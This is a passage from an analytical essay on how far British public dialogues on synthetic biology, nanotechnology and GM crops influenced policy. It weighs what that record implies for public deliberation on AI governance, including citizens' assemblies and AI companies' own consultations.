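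Others then weakened the chapter's approach. Someone added a prominent "public acceptability" subheading, and another member wrote a box about the dialogue that concentrated on whether participants had supported the research. The summary reduced responsible innovation largely to awareness, training and obeying existing rules. Marris and Calvert attribute these changes to tight deadlines and a habit, common among scientists and officials, of treating the public as an obstacle, not to sabotage. Readers can check the wording against the published roadmap, but the explanation rests on the memory and judgement of two disappointed participants.

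In July 2013 Willetts held up a copy of the roadmap at a London conference as he announced new money for the field. The main programme, Synthetic Biology for Growth, began in 2014. Optimat's *BBSRC Synthetic Biology for Growth Programme Economic Impact Evaluation* (2024) puts its cost at £114 million and the initial investment at £102 million, which is also the budget given in UKRI's *Synthetic Biology for Growth*. The programme paid for six university research centres, facilities for making DNA, equipment for training doctoral students, and a £10 million fund for young companies.

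The roadmap was the idea of the government's innovation agency, which had already identified synthetic biology as a possible billion-pound industry, so the dialogue did not produce the programme. Nor did the government defy the public by spending the money, since participants had given the field their conditional support.

A fairer test is whether the programme met the participants' conditions, but there is little evidence on this. Optimat lists the programme's objectives as competitive research, collaboration, equipment, links with industry and training. One centre, at Nottingham, set out to make useful chemicals from gases such as carbon dioxide, which fits the participants' hopes. Another, run from Cambridge and Norwich, worked on tools for engineering new traits in plants, a use that had worried them. Scientists might well have chosen the same mixture without any dialogue. Optimat estimated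 that the programme would return between 2.9 and 3.4 times the investment by 2032, or up to 8.7 times on a broader model. These figures measure total gains to the economy and not how those gains are shared, so they cannot settle the participants' question about who would benefit.

### Responsible innovation in the laboratory

The best evidence of the dialogue's influence is that the councils required the new synthetic biology centres to practise responsible innovation as a condition of that funding. Responsible innovation is a policy approach that asks researchers and funders to anticipate effects, reflect on purposes, include the public and respond to what they learn. The EPSRC had adopted a framework for it in October 2013. *Embedding Responsible Innovation within Synthetic Biology research and innovation* (Pansera, Owen and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2010 dialogue as an important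 input to the council's thinking, alongside the disputes over GM crops and geoengineering.

Pansera and colleagues studied the Bristol centre using documents, 12 interviews from 2017 and the experience of people who ran the work. The centre placed a philosopher alongside its scientists, and researchers in responsible innovation worked within four of its groups. In the group growing red blood cells, this led to a study of the political economy of synthetic blood and an artist's residency. The centre also trained doctoral students and paid for public events. It could not show that any of this had changed how scientists routinely worked, although two of the paper's authors had helped to run the programme and would have had good reason to report such a change.

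The dialogue's influence can be traced from the workshops to a funder's policy, and from there to a philosopher in a Bristol laboratory, but nobody has traced it to a scientist designing an experiment differently. The centres also faced conflicting demands, because the government had funded them to produce economic growth while the councils were asking them to question the assumptions behind that funding.

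### Assessments across several technologies

Synthetic biology may not be typical, so it helps to look at many dialogues together. *Science to the rescue or contingent progress?* (Smallman, 2017) compared 18 reports of British public dialogues held between 2002 and 2011 with 12 expert reports and 11 policy documents on similar subjects, including stem cells, nanotechnology and GM crops. Smallman used software to split each set of documents into short segments and group those that used similar words, then read the groups against the original texts to work out what view of science each expressed.

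In the public reports, people welcomed progress but expected the benefits of any technology to come with some problems, and they thought its worth depended on how people used it. The expert reports treated social and ethical issues separately from the benefits, as risks that more research could measure and manage. The policy documents took the same view as the experts. Smallman concludes that public dialogue had very little impact on policy.

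The method is better at detecting shared assumptions than at detecting influence. A minister can change a rule because of a public workshop and still announce the change in the language of risk management. Officials can also borrow the public's vocabulary and change nothing. All three sets of documents are edited reports, and their authors chose what to include. Still, the finding fits the history of the roadmap, where questions about the purpose of research turned into a paragraph about following the rules.

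Smallman interviewed national policymakers for *'Nothing to do with the science'* (2020) to look for the mechanism. She argues that their faith in science to solve problems affects how they hear the public and whom they accept as an expert. If she is right, running better workshops would achieve little, because the problem is with the people who receive the results.

Some early champions of public dialogue had reached a similar view. James Wilsdon, who co-wrote the 2004 pamphlet that made the case for upstream engagement, returned to the subject ten years later in *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* (Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon, 2014). He and his co-authors admit that advocates like themselves could be accused of "over-promising". They still think public engagement is necessary for opening up decisions about science, but no longer think it is enough. They argue that researchers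 had focused too much on how to run a dialogue and too little on what it was for, and that institutions could use one to win trust for a course they had already chosen. The essay draws on commentaries by invited researchers and practitioners, so its conclusions rest on experienced judgement rather than new measurements.

Stilgoe and colleagues point out that most innovation happens in companies, while public engagement is overwhelmingly about universities and other public bodies. This limits even the best-run dialogue, because a research council can change only the research it pays for.

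### The case for gradual influence

The funders reply that influence builds up slowly and in places where critics don't look. Middleton (2014), a BBSRC staff member, points out in the case study *BBSRC* that the councils tracked the synthetic biology dialogue's effects for three years. Six months after the report's launch, the evaluators conducted follow-up telephone interviews and a short survey of 24 participants. The councils commissioned all of this themselves, and asking people where a dialogue has had influence is likely to turn up more successes than failures.

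Some support comes from a civil servant on the roadmap group, who had less of a stake in the matter. He said in 2012 that working with social scientists had made his department think about wider social concerns as well as scientific risks. Marris and Calvert, who report the remark, thought they had achieved much less.

Sciencewise, the government-funded programme that co-sponsored the dialogue, has supported more than 30 such exercises since 2004. In *STS and democracy co-produced?*, Pallett and Chilvers draw on interviews with most of the main people who set up and ran the programme. They criticise Sciencewise, which they think settled on a rigid format and came to rely on large market research companies. But they conclude that many of its dialogues had "concrete and traceable impacts on policy decisions". Their examples are a change in the rules on animal research in 2014, a decision in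 2010 to fund more than 50 community energy projects, and the legalisation of mitochondrial donation, a form of IVF that uses genetic material from three people to prevent an inherited disease.

This is compatible with Smallman's results, because Pallett and Chilvers count decisions, while she compared outlooks. But two of their three examples concern regulation, and the third is a programme of energy projects. None shows a research funder choosing one line of science over another. The EPSRC's 2008 healthcare call is a better candidate for that.

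Sciencewise gives mitochondrial donation as one of its strongest examples. Weeks (2026), the programme's director, writes in *Sciencewise* that every dialogue the programme supports must have a clear link to a policy decision. In 2012 the fertility regulator commissioned a dialogue on mitochondrial donation that included more than 1,000 members of the public and almost 2,000 other interested people. The technique became legal in 2015, and in the summer of 2025 the British press reported the birth of eight babies free of mitochondrial disease, with little of the earlier alarm about "designer babies". Weeks credits the dialogue with revealing people's ethical concerns so that the regulations could address them.

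The claim about the regulations is plausible, because the body that commissioned the dialogue was responsible for the field and a decision was coming. The claim about public calm is harder to establish. Britain had regulated embryo research for decades, and healthy babies may have reassured people more than any consultation. Scientists in Newcastle had developed the technique before the dialogue began, so participants could influence whether and how clinics used it, but not whether anyone researched it.

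## How the record is argued for and against early deliberation on AI

Public bodies funded or licensed the technologies that the British dialogues discussed, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. But people have drawn lessons for AI from the earlier disputes since well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In 2018 the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, incoming president of the British Science Association, warned of a backlash against AI "potentially similar to the one we had with GM", according to City A.M.'s *Top scientist warns that artificial intelligence could suffer a ‘backlash’*. He wanted more transparency so that AI could reach its potential, which is the instrumental case for engagement.

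The full argument from the earlier technologies to AI needs four premises:

1. Consulting the public late made the dispute over GM crops worse.
2. Engaging the public earlier produces better results.
3. The main directions of AI research and development are still open.
4. The people who set those directions would act on what the public told them.

Advocates rarely state all four claims, and how many they need depends on their motive. Those who mainly want to prevent a backlash rely on the two historical claims, because even a consultation that changes nothing might calm people down. Advocates who think people are entitled to a say don't need those claims, but a say is worth little if companies have already settled the direction of AI or if nobody acts on what people say.

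### Who draws on the record

In a 2023 article in The Conversation, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study innovation, argued that people in nanotechnology saw the resistance to GM crops, feared the same for their own work, and so brought in a wide range of outsiders. The resulting partnerships and agreed standards, they said, helped the technology to thrive. They complained that AI policy was far more closed, with the White House consulting chief executives and the Senate preferring technical experts. Their evidence comes mainly from American programmes, which convened researchers, officials and campaigners, and does not include the British juries and workshops.

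Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, examined 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and found them divided on whether AI resembles earlier technologies. A European Parliament document claimed that even the internet and mobile phones were no guide to AI. Ulnicane and colleagues disagreed and drew six lessons from general research on emerging technologies. One is that the state should enable public participation, and another is to learn from responsible innovation. The latter connects their argument indirectly to the British record, because the 2010 synthetic biology dialogue helped shape the research councils' version of responsible innovation.

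Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote the 2014 essay admitting to "over-promising" on public engagement, still recommends engagement for AI. Stilgoe (2024), in *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens’ assemblies can help*, begins by noting how few people now make the decisions. He was responding to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. Stilgoe (2023) used the 1975 Asilomar conference in California as a warning. Scientists there set the agenda and agreed safety guidelines for their own work on recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering. He thought a 2017 conference on AI repeated some of their mistakes.

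In *An ELSI for AI* (2025), the sociologist Alondra Nelson proposes a programme for AI similar to the one on "ethical, legal and social implications" (ELSI) that the Human Genome Project funded out of its own budget. It would build ethical research into technical work, with steady funding, community engagement and careful collection of evidence. Specialists in genomics are less sure of the model. *Invigorating ELSI* (2025) describes the genomics programme's effect on policy as still "controversial" after 35 years, and Dolan, Lee and Cho question whether a programme funded from a share of the genome institute's own budget can produce policy in the public interest. That doubt would be greater for a programme funded by AI companies.

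Only Maynard and Dudley, among these advocates, base their case on one of the three technologies that Britain debated. The weak influence of the British dialogues therefore doesn't refute the other advocates' arguments, though those dialogues don't offer them much support either.

### Late consultation and the GM dispute

Opposition to GM food had grown long before the GM Nation? debate of 2003. Between 1996 and 1999 it rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. It rose in nearly every EU country, so the increase probably had more to do with shared causes, such as mad cow disease and the arrival of GM imports, than with the British government's timetable for consultation. Opposition in the MORI polls fell when the debate took place.

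The United States counts against the idea that the harm may have come from having no earlier debate. It held no national debate like GM Nation? and its farmers adopted GM crops anyway. Weedkiller-tolerant varieties rose from 17% of the soybean area in 1997 to 96% in 2025, according to the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, writing for GeekWire in 2026. Americans did argue for years about labelling, but the lack of early consultation was clearly not enough to produce a European-style revolt.

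The British public was consulted late, which limited what it could influence. This supports consulting people earlier to make better or fairer choices, but it does not show that doing so would have prevented the dispute.

### The backlash that never came

Advocates of early deliberation can point to nanotechnology, but it is unclear whether public engagement made the difference. Officials feared a repeat of the GM controversy, organisers engaged the public early, and no revolt followed. In Making Science Public's *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* (2018), Brigitte Nerlich, who has long followed public discussion of nanotechnology and synthetic biology, observed that the expected outcry never came "despite of (or because of)" all this activity, and the outcome fits either reading.

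Nobody can show that public engagement prevented an outcry, because there is no comparison showing what would have happened without it. There are also good reasons to doubt that the British exercises calmed the country. Nerlich notes that public awareness of nanotechnology stayed low. The EPSRC's healthcare workshops had 88 participants in a population of about 60 million. People who had heard of neither nanotechnology nor the workshops cannot have been reassured by them. Synthetic biology had its own dialogue and no outcry, but Nerlich thought even fewer people had heard of synthetic biology than of nanotechnology. Low awareness explains the lack of outcry in both cases at least as well as engagement does.

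Maynard and Dudley suggest that early deliberation could prevent a backlash without mass participation. If outsiders help experts find hazards and agree standards early, there may be no scandal for the public to react to. This is plausible, though Maynard helped to lead the American work on nanotechnology's risks and so has some stake in its success. This explanation also fits Britain poorly, since the government there was slow to fund research on the hazards and there was still no general backlash. Maynard and Dudley do recall some hostility to the field, including protests and a bombing campaign by extremists against nanotechnology researchers.

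The better evidence for earlier engagement is the EPSRC's 2008 funding call, where the public plausibly changed a decision. That case is relevant to the quality of research choices but not to whether engagement prevents a public revolt.

Even if the workshops had reassured people about nanotechnology, a dialogue on AI might not have the same effect. Nerlich already thought in 2018 that public awareness of AI was quite high and that opinion was dividing between enthusiasm and dread. A dialogue held now would include people who use AI at work.

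### How much of AI is still open

AI as a whole is already too widely used and too controversial in 2026 for public engagement to count as upstream. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February and passed a billion monthly users in June. Google's Gemini had more than 900 million monthly users, and Meta reported a billion for its own assistant. Maynard and Dudley had warned in 2023 that the window for early engagement was "closing fast".

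Some decisions about AI are still at an early stage, as some about nanotechnology were in 2004. Developers have yet to decide what many future systems will do, how much they will do without human approval, and which scientific or social problems they will work on. Existing systems are also easier to alter than a crop variety that took ten years to breed. A company can revise the rules for a chatbot's behaviour in months, though it can't so easily reverse its spending on data centres or the habits of a billion users. Public deliberation could therefore still affect what chatbots may say to children, even if it comes too late to decide whether chatbots should exist.

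"AI" is an awkward subject for a single debate, as "nanotechnology" was. The World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who wished people had "spent less time worrying about the 'ology'" and more time finding out which worries were real. He thought they had lost about ten years this way.

The way developers make these choices is also hard for the public to picture. In Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025), a response to Nelson's proposal, Nerlich points out that people can picture a scientist snipping a gene, but many of the decisions that matter most in AI are mathematical. Developers choose a quantity for the system to maximise, and an automatic process adjusts the system until it scores well. Telling a developer to "be fair" does not settle which measure of fairness to use, or how much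 accuracy to give up for it. Nerlich finds that most community engagement deals with applications and interfaces and leaves the core design to experts.

She is right about the choice of measure, but much of what the public asked in earlier dialogues needed no mathematics. Participants in the synthetic biology workshops wanted to know what the work was for and what the scientists stood to gain. People can ask an AI laboratory both questions without knowing how it trains a model.

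### Who would act on the answer

A research council spends public money, answers to ministers, and can write a public preference into its next call for proposals. An AI company, by contrast, chooses its research under pressure from investors and competitors, and has no duty to explain why it rejected a recommendation. The political theorist Landemore says that a handful of frontier companies and a couple of governments currently decide for everyone else.

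Public funders have limited influence over the direction of AI. In 2023 UK Research and Innovation, which brings together the research councils, announced £31 million over five years for work on responsible AI. Stilgoe, who helped to lead the programme, admitted that this seemed small beside private investment. Even if a public dialogue decided how all of that money was spent, it would barely change the main direction of AI.

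The companies have also run their own consultations. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants voted on statements such as "the AI should not be toxic" and could add their own. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. According to Landemore, this model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of a model trained on the company's internal principles.

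This is better evidence of influence than anything in the British record, because the researchers could compare the model that the public had shaped with one that it had not. The EPSRC's healthcare dialogue offered no such comparison. The experiment also gives some support to the substantive case, as the public's version was better by one measure. But the participants were choosing how a chatbot should behave. Nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build more powerful models, how fast, for which uses or for whose profit. Stilgoe says the companies are interested in "questions of design, not regulation".

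The experiment did not become normal practice. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. A small internal team wrote it with advice from outside experts and the model itself, and Landemore complains that Claude's users had no part in it. Anthropic came closer to the subject of purposes in 2025, when nearly 81,000 users told an AI interviewer how they used the technology and what they hoped to use it for. The company could draw on their answers in its plans but was not bound by them.

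Other companies' exercises had similar limits:

| Exercise | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's community forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Trial methods for gathering public views on the use of AI |
| Meta's two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivities and the storage of data |

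Landemore, who advised the OpenAI programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach would allow. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar findings from interviews with nine practitioners in AI companies and three outside specialists, held between September 2022 and January 2023. Practitioners liked the idea of participation but found it expensive, scattered among separate teams and hard to apply to systems with no single use. Groves and colleagues concluded that it gave participants no power to decide and had little lasting effect on the laboratories. Twelve interviews are a small sample, but people who favour participation were probably more willing to talk, which makes the gloomy conclusion more believable.

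Landemore still wants the companies to lead, because only they can question hundreds of millions of people in a week. She proposes a quick worldwide consultation through chatbots, then online discussions among the participants, and finally citizens' assemblies in every country. Unlike the companies in their own exercises, she would ask people what AI is for and what it should never do. She expects the resulting document to have moral but not legal force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Her plan explains how companies could find out what people want, but gives them only a modest reason to act on it when doing so is expensive.

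Governments have more power to act on public advice, and the clearest successes of British dialogue were in regulation. In spring 2026 an assembly of 99 people in Edinburgh discussed AI for a day. Its subjects, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, were skills, national infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. The Scottish and UK governments could act on advice about all of these, but that would not determine what a private laboratory studies next.

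### Public error and binding assemblies

Some campaigners want the decisions of citizens' assemblies to be legally binding, so that acting on them does not depend on goodwill. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* (2026) reports that Pull the Plug, a British group founded in late 2025 by a former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, calls for such assemblies on how AI should be developed. The group describes them as "juries of ordinary people, informed by experts", and wants the government to fund them and carry out their decisions. On 28 February 2026 it joined other groups in a march past AI companies' London offices, which drew about 300 people at its peak.

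Making citizens' assemblies binding would address the main weakness of the British dialogues, which was that institutions could ignore what participants said. It would also make mistakes more harmful. Critics object that much of the public has been misinformed about vaccines, GM foods and nuclear power, and that binding assemblies would give such errors the force of law. This objection partly resembles Joyce Tait's fear that opinion would displace evidence in decisions about science.

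Supporters reply that an assembly pays a small number of people to spend time on the subject and hear experts, so the wider public's beliefs about GM food are poor evidence of what an assembly would decide. This is a good reply, but members may still disagree with the experts after hearing them. The small groups that studied GM in 2003 ended up wanting a delay. Whether that was an error depends on their reasons. It would be a factual mistake to believe that approved GM food had poisoned people, but wanting to keep a few companies from controlling seed is a judgement about power, which evidence on food safety can't refute.

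A precedent from the United States is more encouraging. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings and obtained a pause in the work. Seven residents, including a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, then met twice a week for four months to hear both sides. None had experience in biology research, according to Cambridge Day. They recommended allowing the research under strict safety rules, which the council made law in 1977. The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, argue that this participation built trust and helped the city become a centre of biotechnology. Having Harvard and MIT there must have helped too.

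The residents' advice mattered because the council had authority over every laboratory in the city. An equivalent for AI is hard to find. Michael John Gorman, director of the MIT Museum, recommends Cambridge as a model but concedes in MIT's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026) that recombinant DNA was "a contained problem in a handful of laboratories", while AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms. A British assembly could bind the British government, which could set conditions for selling AI in Britain but could not tell a laboratory in California what to research. The Cambridge board dealt with safety and left the purposes of the research to the scientists.

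### Fading opposition and the force of protest

Etzioni draws the opposite lesson from GM crops, that opposition will pass with time. In Europe, the share of people concerned about GM ingredients in food fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019, though changes in the survey questions may explain some of the drop. In America, researchers found that compulsory labels made almost no difference to what shoppers bought. Etzioni expects hostility to AI-written text to fade too, because readers often cannot recognise such text, it costs almost nothing to produce, and voluntary labels can serve those who object.

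If he is right, fear of a backlash is a weaker reason to consult anyone. His argument does not affect the other reasons, since people can be entitled to a say in something they will later get used to. It also covers only text, and a reader who stops caring whether a person wrote a paragraph may still care about losing a job or about an automated decision in court. The European figures show that attitudes can soften while policy stays the same. In 2018, European farmers grew only about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

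Protest explains much of that gap. In 1998 and 1999 campaigners pushed the major supermarkets into removing GM ingredients from their products, and several European governments banned crops that the EU had approved. The EU then approved no new GM crops until 2004. The protests were often small, but they came when the press was already hostile, and the campaigners had allies in government, including Green parties. GM Nation? involved far more people in an orderly discussion but had only a minor influence on policy.

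The success of the GM campaign suggests that pressure on companies and ministers may change the course of AI where public workshops do not. But the GM campaigners had advantages that AI protesters lack. Growers reached the public through a few supermarket chains, and shoppers lost nothing by buying ordinary soya. AI companies deal directly with their users, many of whom would miss the product. Protest can also succeed whether or not the protesters are right, so the victory over GM crops is evidence of what influences a government, but not of what a well-informed public would have chosen.
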